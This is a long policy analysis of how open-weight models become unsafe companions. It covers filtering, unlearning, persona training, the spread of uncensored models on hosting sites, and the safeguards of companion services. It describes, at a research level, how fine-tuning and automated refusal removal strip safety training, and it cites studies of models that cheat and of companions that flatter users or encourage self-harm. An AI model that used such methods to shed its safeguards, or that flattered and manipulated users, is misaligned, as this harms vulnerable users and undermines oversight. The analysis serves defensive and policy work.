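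In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge. They removed the fifth of the dataset most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

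| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression as after document filtering. General ability hardly suffered, though biology, the closest neighbouring subject, suffered somewhat more. The advantage also grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people use are larger than these. But the 2.09 million tokens needed to restore the knowledge is still very little, since Felladrin's tiny role-play model used 9 million in its last stage alone. And when Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the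 suppressed models ended up no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered ones.

Document filtering failed here after about 0.1 million tokens, but it held up for 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models differed in size and training, and the tests also measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer specialist questions, while the test here measured how well it predicted medical papers, which a model can probably get better at just by picking up their vocabulary and style. A claim that a safeguard survives a given number of fine-tuning tokens means little unless it specifies the test.

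### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or behaviour from a finished model, which is much cheaper than pretraining a new one, but the effect usually doesn't last. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading unlearning and safety-training methods within dozens of steps.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a tamper-resistant training method that simulates attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks work less well. *SLDR* (2026), a paper about a later defence, describes TAR as a way to maintain safety constraints even after extensive fine-tuning. But O'Brien and colleagues report that outside tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 showed that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged abilities it was not meant to change.

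This gap between developers' tests and outside tests is common. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues put the best result in outside tests at several hundred training steps, and say that the methods that last longest tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. They suggest that developers have trained each defence against too narrow a range of attacks.

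Much of this work targets knowledge. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove behaviour, which is closer to the companion problem. They deliberately gave copies of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model one of two unwanted behaviours. One copy cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to a wrong answer. The other, trained only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to many kinds of unrelated questions.

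The PEARL method starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. A model trained only on answers that are good from the first word never practises this. The table gives the rate of bad behaviour for the two copies, with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers for comparison.

| | Before treatment | After treatment | After retraining on the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
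| Harmful answers, PEARL | 29.5% | 1.0% | Under 2% (18,000 examples) |
| Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 29.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% (18,000 examples) |
| Cheating, PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 21.8% (2,000 examples) |
| Cheating, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.3% | 5.9% | 35.5% (2,000 examples) |

PEARL did better in all of these comparisons, although on a smaller Qwen model ordinary fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 new examples of cheating. The result for harmful answers is impressive, but role-play training is probably more like the cheating case. The insecure code contained no harmful advice and only indirectly led the model to give it, while the cheating examples directly demonstrated the behaviour being trained. Juno's training logs would do the same, because they would repeatedly show her flirting with her listener and taking his side.

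PEARL might be more useful against accidental damage. After He and colleagues trained the treated model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, its cheating rate rose only from 2.0% to 4.1%.

Merging and quantisation can also weaken safety. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds no reliable way to certify that a safe model is still safe after them.

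### Training a safe persona into the weights

Safe-Role Internalization gives the model a good character of its own. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a large model invent a fictional person who is honest, kind and good at most tasks. The large model then answered 609 questions from personality tests and a values survey as that person, and rewrote them as everyday situations. In one, the character has just moved house and a neighbour invites them to a small gathering. The researchers added 240 harmful requests, with refusals based on the character's principles, and fine-tuned six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on the combined data.

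For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the safe persona and 15.3% against the comparison copy. When an attack got the model past its opening refusal, the gap widened to 16.5% against 42.6%, which fits the idea that conventional safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. The safe persona also fully answered 54% of harmless requests that sound alarming, against 30% for the comparison copy, so ordinary users would get fewer needless refusals.

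Models that already had safety training improved less, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse. Attacks that bypassed its opening refusal succeeded 22.5% of the time before the persona training and 28.6% after.

Pang and colleagues did not test whether the safe persona survives further fine-tuning. It might last longer than plain refusals, because the training spreads the safe behaviour through the whole answer. But role-play fine-tuning is meant to replace one character with another, and Li and colleagues' finding about mentions of being an AI suggests that companion data may overwrite a model's identity first. A fair test would be to train the safe-persona model and the comparison copy on the same role-play logs, then compare both their refusals and their replies to distressed users.

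The method could be useful even if it failed that test. Unlike SaRFT, a developer can apply it before release, and it could still help with role-play that relies on a character card alone. On one 4-billion-parameter model, training the safe role into the weights cut the average attack success rate to 18.8%, compared with 33.0% for describing the same role in the prompt. The attacks included role-play jailbreaks, but not a long, ordinary romance with a character like Juno.

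### Removing knowledge and shaping a relationship style

Filtering training data has worked well for biology but poorly for toxic language and for willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove, while a general tendency doesn't depend on such facts. They tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues' review draws the same distinction, but the two papers share their lead authors, so this is not independent support.

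If the hypothesis is right, affection is an even worse target for filtering than toxicity. It appears in novels, letters, film scripts, advice columns and forum posts about dogs. A developer that managed to remove it all would have a model that couldn't help with a wedding speech or comfort someone after a funeral. A model also doesn't need much accuracy to be affectionate. A slightly clumsy "I missed you today" still conveys affection, whereas a laboratory procedure with two steps missing is useless.

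Flattery is harder still, because it depends on the situation as well as the words. A filter that checks only the sentence "You were right to walk out" can't distinguish good support from dangerous flattery, because the difference depends on what happened before the user walked out.

Role-play logs such as PIPPA are free to download, so people building companion personas don't face the shortage of good training data that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers down. Even if a developer produced a source model that was bad at romance, a hobbyist could improve it with public data in an evening or two.

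Filtering could also make a companion less safe. A model probably can't notice that a user's partner is controlling, or that a user who jokes about not being around next year is serious, unless it has read about such things. Rathi and Radford cite two studies in which removing undesirable text made it harder to teach models the right refusals. In their own experiment, however, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more easily than the unfiltered one. Filtering text about relationships may have effects closer to those in the earlier studies, because a companion needs to be able to discuss manipulation and despair rather than only refuse to.

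Many adults also want what a strict developer would remove. They write romance novels, play out fantasies with a character or enjoy being flattered, and the developer can't know at training time which of them the model will harm. The developer has a better chance of influencing the model's defaults, such as whether it encourages a lonely user to ring a friend. The *INTIMA* results suggest a need to improve these defaults, which reach people who use the model with only a character card.

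### Sexual content involving minors

Adults have a legitimate interest in romance and adult fiction, but not in content that sexualises children. A developer can therefore be much stricter about sexual content involving children, as long as the model can still talk to a survivor of abuse or a worried parent.

Removing abuse material from the training data is necessary, but it may not be enough. A model learns about adult sexuality from lawful text and about childhood from stories, school pages and parenting advice, and it may be able to combine the two. More generally, Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Models can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from the few French phrases in its English training documents.

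The developer can't remove childhood from the training data, so it would have to remove adult sexual content. That might make it harder for the source model to combine the two, but it would also make the model somewhat less useful to novelists, sex educators and adult role-players. The safeguard would be fragile because adult fine-tunes put lawful sexual material back. Their makers could restore part of the dangerous ability without intending to or using any illegal text. Nobody has measured how much this happens in language models, but Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic abuse material.

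Casper and colleagues also discuss teaching models false beliefs, for example about how to obtain abuse material. This might hinder someone looking for it, but it doesn't help when the harmful product is the text itself, because the model needs no particular fact to write it. The approach has also had trouble with hazards that do depend on facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately incorrect biology and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

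The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which can be strict here because it hinders legitimate users so little. However, role-play fine-tuning tends to weaken it.

### Filters that run beside the model

A developer can publish a safety classifier, a separate filter for messages, along with the weights. Role-play fine-tuning can't damage it, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

So a published classifier mainly helps people who already want one. The company that sells Juno as an app could run it on every message at modest cost, though users would face false alarms like those that ruined innocent AI Dungeon stories. The listener who chats with her at home has little reason to install it, and he can switch it off if it interrupts the story. A classifier built to catch weapons questions would also miss most of the harms that matter in a companion, such as Juno's nightly hints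 that her listener's friends don't understand him.

### Licence terms

Licences set what people may do with a model without changing the model, and they vary widely. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3 prohibits exploiting children, encouraging self-harm and passing off the model's output as human, but has no general ban on sexual role-play with adults. Google's policy for Gemma 2 prohibits sexually explicit content made for gratification and gives sexual chatbots as an example, with exceptions for artistic and educational work. Mistral Nemo and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 use the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek's recent models use the MIT licence. These standard open-source licences don't mention sex or companionship, and none of the five developers prohibits companions as such.

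A company that wants to sell an adult companion can therefore avoid Google's rule by starting from Mistral's model. The rule mostly affects people who are willing to follow it, including some whose uses are harmless.

There is no well-known case of an original developer suing a companion maker over an open-weight licence. The founders who openly told reporters in 2024 that they had built on Llama can't have been very worried about Meta's reaction. OpenAI's letter to Janitor AI concerned closed models.

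Better detection might make licences more useful. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, or test whether two models share a source. These could identify a fine-tuned model posted for public download. They help less with a companion app, because outsiders see only its messages while the weights stay on a server.

### Limited release

A developer can also hold back the weights, at least for a while. It might first offer the model through its own servers, or give the files only to approved testers, and watch for unexpected problems. This matters for companions because problems such as flattery may show up only after many people have used a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not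 do the same with gpt-oss, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

A developer can also release a model only partially, by keeping some layers on its own server, tying the model to particular hardware or encrypting it. Casper and colleagues consider these methods immature. Splitting a model slows every reply, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and the encryption methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters. Many role-players choose open weights for privacy and a character that no company can change, and all three methods would take these away.

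*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting release misses the real weakness, because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models too. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is fair for the training itself, but a company that offers fine-tuning still runs the resulting model, so it can inspect the training data, monitor the conversations and close the account.

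The stronger objection to limited release, at least for companions, is that many developers would have to adopt it for it to work. A lab that held back its next model for six months might learn a good deal about how people become attached to it, but Juno's maker would spend those months fine-tuning another lab's model.

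## Can the sites that host models limit their spread?

Model hosts can delete models that break their rules and make others harder to find. But they can rarely stop a popular model from circulating, because other accounts and sites already have copies. They also have no easy way to spot a role-play fine-tune that accidentally lost its refusals, since its maker may not know and the problem won't appear in its description.

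### How an altered model spreads

An altered model usually starts as a full-size file on Hugging Face, the largest host. Other accounts quantise it into smaller files that run on home computers. Copies then appear on other hosts and in registries such as Ollama's, which supplies models to the Ollama program on a user's computer. Developers build some of these models into chatbots and other applications.

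*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), maps this chain in the most detail. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything uploaded by 15 prolific makers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and linked 12,360 of them to the removal of safety training. These were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), puts the number of models on the site at more than 3 million, so the 12,360 uploads equal about 0.4% of that number.

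Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals accounted for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to 1.9.

Uncensored models are mostly made and compressed by different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, 61% of them only once, and at least 1,011 published compressed copies, with an overlap of 24%. Compression is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The busiest is partly automated and takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far. A maker can therefore upload one large file and leave others to publish compressed copies.

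Until the end of October 2025, about 89 new original models with refusals removed appeared each month. Making one required a working knowledge of a model's internals or a suitable set of training data. In November, a newly released program automated the job, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The program accounts for only a little over half of the new models, and the remaining 150 or so a month still exceed the old rate, so automation may not be the whole explanation. However, some of these may also have been made with the program, since 21% of all the originals carry no sign of the method used.

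The number of applications grew earlier, and its growth sped up months before removal became automatic. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140–188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs attributes this growth to Ollama, which 43% of the projects mention in their instructions, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the projects, mainly because Ollama's registry offers it by default. The timing fits 10a Labs' explanation, but AI coding tools also made small applications much easier to write in 2025, which could have caused the same rise.

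Only 92 of the 1,643 projects were for sexual role-play (76) or storytelling (16), and they attracted little attention, averaging 3.7 "stars", GitHub's version of a like. These figures are probably a poor measure of demand. Somebody who wants to talk to Juno at home can use SillyTavern with any model and doesn't need a new application. Companies that sell companions also seldom publish their code. General-purpose uncensored chatbots, the largest group at 37%, can play characters too.

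### How reliable the counts are

The main weakness of these figures is that one language model did all the sorting. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also counted repositories (the folders in which people publish files), and the same weights can be in many of them. It left out private repositories and other hosts, and GitHub's limit of 1,000 results per search cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese projects. None of the counts measures how many people use the models.

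In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) checked their results more carefully but used a looser definition. They started from a set of models that people had already labelled and traced the links between models and their sources. A model is probably uncensored if its page lists an uncensored source model or a dataset with refusals removed. A program trained on these links identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025. The researchers ran 84 of them on harmful prompts and concluded that all 84 were uncensored.

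Of the 11,598 models listed, 8,647 (about three-quarters) were compressed copies. The list also includes models that never had safety training, such as GPT-J, which Pygmalion and Chai's Eliza were built on. The total is therefore not comparable with 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals, and the two studies together don't show how quickly the supply has grown.

Lin and colleagues found much more role-play than 10a Labs did. The descriptions of 3,446 models, 30% of the total, mentioned adult role-play. Among 52 websites that ran uncensored open-weight models, 37 offered it. Two of the seven directories the researchers searched for websites list only adult chatbots, which raises the website figure. The researchers also classed adult role-play as malicious in itself, so their count of "malicious" services includes many that may be lawful.

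One of the 52 was Muah.ai, the companion site breached in 2024. From users' discussions on Discord, Lin and colleagues traced two of the site's chat models to uncensored fine-tunes of open-weight models from Mistral and Meta, which the site had renamed. Muah.ai is therefore a documented case of a companion service built on altered open models, but this evidence doesn't establish which model was running at the time of the breach, or whether the unaltered versions would have refused the same requests.

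### What the hosts forbid

Hugging Face's policy deals more with what a model is for than with whether it refuses requests. Anyone who uploads a model must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the site's rules. Hugging Face can delete content and suspend accounts. It bans any sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The policy also prohibits models designed to produce malicious code. None of these clauses rules out adult fiction, or uncensored models as such.

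Hugging Face added the duty on uploaders under pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which announced the change in November 2025. eSafety had warned the company that Australians were using models from the site to create abuse material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) adds that hosts may have to provide reporting tools and discourage people from storing abuse material. The new terms apply to every account holder, including those outside Australia.

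The appropriate steps are less clear for text than for images. The maker of Juno's fine-tune could remove every role-play log with a child character from the training data, say so on the model card and test the finished model. These steps would be worthwhile, since UpGuard found people using hobbyist derivatives for sexual role-play about children. But a maker who took none of them might face no consequences unless somebody complained.

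| Host | Sexual content involving minors | Adult sexual text | Uncensored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Banned | Banned if used for harassment or made without consent | No general ban; bans models designed for malicious code |
| Ollama | Covered by its ban on illegal content | Possibly covered by its ban on "offensive" content | No specific rule |
| GitHub | Banned, along with tools meant to create it | Restricts pornographic text, with room for artistic and educational work | No specific rule |

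Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) are short and general. Users must be at least 18, obey the law and not transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content", and Ollama can close their accounts. The content rule could cover a great deal of adult fiction if read literally, but Ollama evidently doesn't read it that way, since its own registry offers an uncensored model family by default.

GitHub forbids projects that encourage the use of AI to make child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project in context, including its settings, its marketing and the support its maintainers give. This approach suits role-play software because the code that sends Juno's messages to a model looks the same whatever she writes, while an opening message or a list of sample characters shows much more about what the project is for.

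### Flags, gates and deletions

The mildest measure is Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" flag. According to guidelines quoted by ConductAtlas, uploaders can add the flag themselves, and it displays a warning that visitors can click through. Staff sometimes ask uploaders to add it, as Hugging Face employee davanstrien did in *Add not-for-all-audiences tag*. Lin and colleagues found the flag on 1,916 of their 11,598 models (16.52%), but misread it as meaning that the company had identified those models as breaking its policy. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* gives the flag's purpose as sparing people violent and sexual content they hadn't asked for. It does that reasonably well, but it doesn't stop people who are looking for an adult model.

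A gate goes slightly further by making people accept conditions before downloading the files. The maker can use it to state what the model is for, and it may deter a casual visitor. It can't control what happens after the download, and anyone who accepts the conditions could publish a compressed copy elsewhere without a gate.

Deletion is the strongest measure, and Hugging Face uses it unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In early October the company deleted one whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. A similar model from the same maker stayed up behind an access gate, and other makers' models with much the same advertising also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't explain the difference. If deletion depends on the wording of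 a model's page, a maker can avoid it by choosing a less explicit name.

Enforcement has been patchy even where the rules are clear. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site made to generate pornographic images of celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. In July 2026, OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* recorded that researchers at AI Forensics got fake nudes from seven of nine image-editing tools on the site without having to bypass any safeguard. Such models should be easier to catch than a language model that will role-play with a child character, because an image model's purpose is often obvious from its file name or sample pictures.

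Hugging Face relies heavily on complaints. Its help page, *Moderation*, explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion, which may discourage people who don't want their names next to an accusation. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company promised to intervene in disputes between users and makers "only when necessary". ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that the company has kept the right to act against other kinds of content as AI develops, so it could become stricter without waiting for a new law.

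A host could also test models itself. Lin and colleagues rejected this for their own study because each model takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing 3 million would take one machine at least 57 years. But a host doesn't need to test them all. Only about 8% of their uncensored models, or some 920, had more than 10,000 downloads, and at ten minutes each, one machine could install those in under a week. Running a fixed set of prompts about child characters and suicidal users with a character card would also catch fine-tunes that had become unsafe by accident, which a search for the word "uncensored" would miss.

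### Would it help to act against a few accounts?

Hugging Face could remove more than half of the compressed copies by closing the three busiest copying accounts. Closing the accounts of three typical model makers would remove only three models. 10a Labs calls the copying stage the narrowest point in the chain. Removing copies could matter because people who want a chatbot right away will often take whatever is easiest to get. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker. He said determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but doing so is different from offering the results to everyone.

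The case against restricting these accounts is that almost anyone could do their work. Quantisation needs no training data and little skill. About a thousand other accounts already publish compressed copies, and together they made nearly 4,000 of the 8,164 copies. The busiest account fills public requests, so if it stopped, the people making them would presumably ask somebody else.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how volunteers re-uploaded image models that another host, Civitai, had deleted, and built an index to help people find the copies. Text models have spread to other hosts even without such deletions. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 uncensored text models, a third of those they studied, on at least one of five other sites, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope.

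One of the three busiest accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies, some time after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many do, or how many had no other compressed version. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account and its copies. Comparing downloads before and after the removal would be the best available test of whether hosting sites can limit the spread of models, but nobody has published such a comparison.

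Closing these accounts would probably reduce casual use for a while but do little to stop committed hobbyists, who know where to ask. It would also remove a lot of harmless material. The third-busiest account has published more than 26,000 models, and only a small share are uncensored. 10a Labs gives that share as 6%, but its own count of 364 copies is 1.4% of the total. It gives 80% and 74% for the other two accounts, and those figures need checking before anyone uses them to decide which accounts to close.

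Changing a registry's default listings might achieve more with less damage. If Ollama stopped listing an uncensored family by default, new developers would be more likely to start with a model that still had its safety training, and adults who wanted uncensored models could still find them. The effect on companions would be modest, though, because much role-play already runs on general-purpose models, which a rule about uncensored models wouldn't cover.

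### What deletion would cost

A host that deleted models by keyword would often delete the wrong ones. Of the 17,727 repositories that 10a Labs' search returned, 30% had nothing to do with removing safeguards. A host that used Lin and colleagues' broader definition would have to delete Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter base model, which had almost 20 million downloads, and Pygmalion, which is part of the hobby's history and which people still download.

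Writers and adult role-players would lose a lawful pastime, or at least a private way to pursue it. Some would go back to general-purpose models that refuse violent or sexual scenes. Others would move to small companion sites, whose owners can read their chats and may run an uncensored model anyway. That is worse than using a model on a home computer for someone who uses explicit fiction to work through past abuse, as one AI Dungeon player did.

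Researchers also need to download altered models to measure how they behave, and people who build safety filters need examples of the text those filters should catch. Refusals can obstruct defensive work. After an AI-driven intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this failed because the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack data, and it advises other companies to have an open model ready on their own servers. An open model need not be uncensored, so this case supports having a choice of models more than it supports hosting any particular one.

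Specialists are divided. Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies a common way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". The developer of a popular program for removing refusals had no reservations, and said that the program simply makes a model answer.

For companions, a narrower policy looks easier to defend than removing models broadly. A host could delete models whose makers advertise sexual content about children or knowingly train on it, label explicit adult models or restrict access to them, and leave other role-play fine-tunes alone unless they fail a test. This policy would still miss people who take an ordinary adult model and supply the child character themselves.

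### Companies that run the models

An inference provider has more control than a hosting site because the model runs on its servers. It can add a filter, limit what customers do, decline to offer a fine-tune, and correct a problem for all its customers at once. It can also choose not to restrict a model if it thinks refusals would hurt its business.

Venice sells access to 144 models, including uncensored ones as well as mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned a well-known maker of uncensored models to alter a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for the result. The weights are public, and volunteers have made 73 further copies, which Venice can no longer change.

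Venice also sells an uncensored role-play model for $0.50 per million input tokens, compared with $0.20 for its general uncensored model. Suppose Juno's card and chat history come to 8,000 tokens each time her listener writes. If he sends 100 messages a day, the input costs her company about 40 cents, plus a charge for her replies. A small companion service can therefore rent an uncensored model that others have altered, without any technical skill or much money.

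Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, removes many of the safeguards from open-weight models and sells access to the results. Its latest model, released at the end of August 2026, is based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A spokesperson told Wright (2026) that the company's models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, but *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* doesn't report any test of this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

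Abliteration's *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* presents the product as a tool for security testers, researchers and government contractors, who can set their own limits on what the model does. It does not mention companions, but the business shows that a provider can drop most refusals and keep a few. That would suit adult role-play better than a very cautious model or one with no limits. However, a ban on writing about self-harm is crude for a companion, because Juno has to be able to talk about it if a user tells her he has been cutting himself.

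A provider's refusal to run a model stops a company from using it only if the company stays with that provider. Juno's company could rent a server and load the fine-tune itself, much as AI Dungeon switched to its own model. That would take some technical skill and cost more for a service with few users, so a provider's rules probably do constrain the smallest companies, but larger ones can afford to leave.

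## What can a companion service control?

A companion service that uses somebody else's model can still choose which model to use, write its instructions, check both users' messages and the model's replies, and direct users to sources of help. Few services do all of this well. In 2025, one service that ran entirely on community fine-tunes checked none of their replies. Another had reported having filters on all its relevant models, but when researchers tested it in 2026, its characters still encouraged simulated users who were planning suicide.

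### One message to Juno

Suppose the company that sells Juno as a phone app has installed every common safeguard. Her listener writes to her as if he were phoning her radio show, and at one in the morning he types, "Maybe this is my last call." He may be bored with the game or suicidal.

A companion service's first safeguard is an age check when a user opens an account. The service can require a date of birth or a scan of an identity document. The first stops only children who give their real age, and neither can identify an adult who is in danger.

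His message then goes through a prompt filter. The simplest kind checks for banned words, and his message contains none. Another kind uses a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, to estimate the probability that he is at risk of self-harm. It might estimate 10% from this message alone, but 60% if it also has the last twenty messages, in which he gave away his record collection. The company decides how high the probability must be before the filter acts.

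If the message passes, the service's software combines it with the hidden system prompt, recent messages and stored notes about the listener. The system prompt contains Juno's description and any safety rules. The notes can make Juno safer, for example by recording that he stopped taking his medication last week. They can also make matters worse, for example if the prompt repeats every night that he considers her his only friend.

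An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. The filter needs the conversation as well as the reply, because a line like "Then let's make it a good one" would be fine from a radio host but terrible as an answer to someone who is suicidal. If the filter blocks a reply, the service can generate another or send a fixed message.

Crisis referral can bypass the model. The app can show a helpline number in a separate panel, which Juno's training can't affect. The service can also send the conversation to a member of staff, who may notice what software misses. But staff usually read it too late to help that night, and a stranger has then seen the user's intimate messages.

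The age check, both filters, the helpline panel and human review work with any model because they run outside it. Safety rules in the system prompt work only if the model follows them. The choice of model still matters to the other steps, because the output filter has to catch more if the model writes more harmful replies.

The choice of model can make a large difference. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models playing the same companion characters. A simulated user tried to draw out harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. In seven-turn conversations, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B behaved harmfully 57.91% of the time, while Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, also open-weight, did so 9.86% of the time. The closed models ranged from 5.39% to 51.06%. A company that can't train a model can still avoid many harmful replies by testing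 several models before it picks one.

### What four services told the Australian regulator

In October 2025, eSafety required the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub and Nomi to describe their safeguards from July to September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, describes in unusual detail what such services run. Percentages in the table are shares of each service's models.

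| Service | Model types | Prompt checks | Output checks | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 52% commercial fine-tunes, 33% own, 15% community fine-tunes | All models | All relevant models | 37 |
| Chai | 44% own, 33% commercial fine-tunes, 22% unmodified commercial | None on 22% | None on 11% | 6.5 |
| Chub | 100% community fine-tunes (56% tuned further by Chub) | Child abuse material only, on 56% | None | 0 |
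| Nomi | 67% unmodified commercial, 17% own, 17% community fine-tunes | Child abuse material on 67%; self-harm and pornography on 50% | Child abuse material on 50%; other figures conflict | 0 |

A community fine-tune is a model that members of a site such as Hugging Face have fine-tuned and shared publicly. The commercial categories may also include open-weight models, so the total share of open-weight derivatives is at least as large as the community share.

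Chub had the weakest checks. It used a list of banned words and phrases to catch requests for child abuse material, but had no way to catch messages about self-harm. It scanned uploaded images on some models. It told eSafety that, for replies, it relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. It had further tuned more than half of its models, but rarely screened the training data for child abuse material and never screened it for self-harm or pornography. Chub therefore depended almost entirely on whatever safety training the volunteers had left in the models.

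Nomi's seven employees spent some time on safety, but the company assigned nobody specifically to it. It didn't check prompts to its own model for self-harm or pornography. It also said that it did no pretraining on that model, which suggests that the model it calls its own is a fine-tune of another organisation's.

The figures for Nomi's output checks are unreliable. According to the text of eSafety's findings, 17% of models lack a check for self-harm and 33% lack one for pornography, but the accompanying chart gives those numbers as the shares that have the checks.

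Chai checked the output of all the models it hosted itself. An outside partner hosted one more model and checked the prompts but not the replies.

Character.AI had the most safeguards, including a stricter model for under-18s and a notice after an hour's use. Its 37 safety staff included 16 moderators: five employees and 11 contractors. Juneja and Lomidze cite 20 million monthly users, which would mean one moderator for every 1.25 million users.

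None of the four services had a robust age check. They relied on app store ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age. Chub had blocked explicit characters in Australia since July 2025, but Australians who searched for some of these characters got a message recommending a VPN, which can disguise a user's location.

Only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai said it switched to a different model when a message suggested self-harm, and that this model provided "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety still listed Chai among the services that gave no referral.

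Responses to child abuse requests also varied. Nomi suspended repeat offenders for seven days, which eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when it found new abuse material in the model's replies, but not when it found references to such material in their prompts. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child abuse material, compared with 47 at Chub, 8 at Chai and 2 at Nomi. These counts also depend on how many people use a service and how easily they can complain, so the low ones aren't reassuring. All 47 of Chub's came from recognised experts rather than ordinary users.

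The three services other than Chub also fine-tuned their models on customers' conversations, and all three said they screened this data for at least some kinds of harmful material. If the screening fails, one user's harmful conversation can influence how the model treats later users.

These percentages are shares of each service's models, so they don't show how many conversations each model handled. eSafety published no totals, but Nomi's figures would fit a service with six models, and the 17% that are community fine-tunes would then be a single model. That model might run nearly every chat or only produce pictures. Chub's case is clearer, because any conversation on its own models must have involved a community fine-tune.

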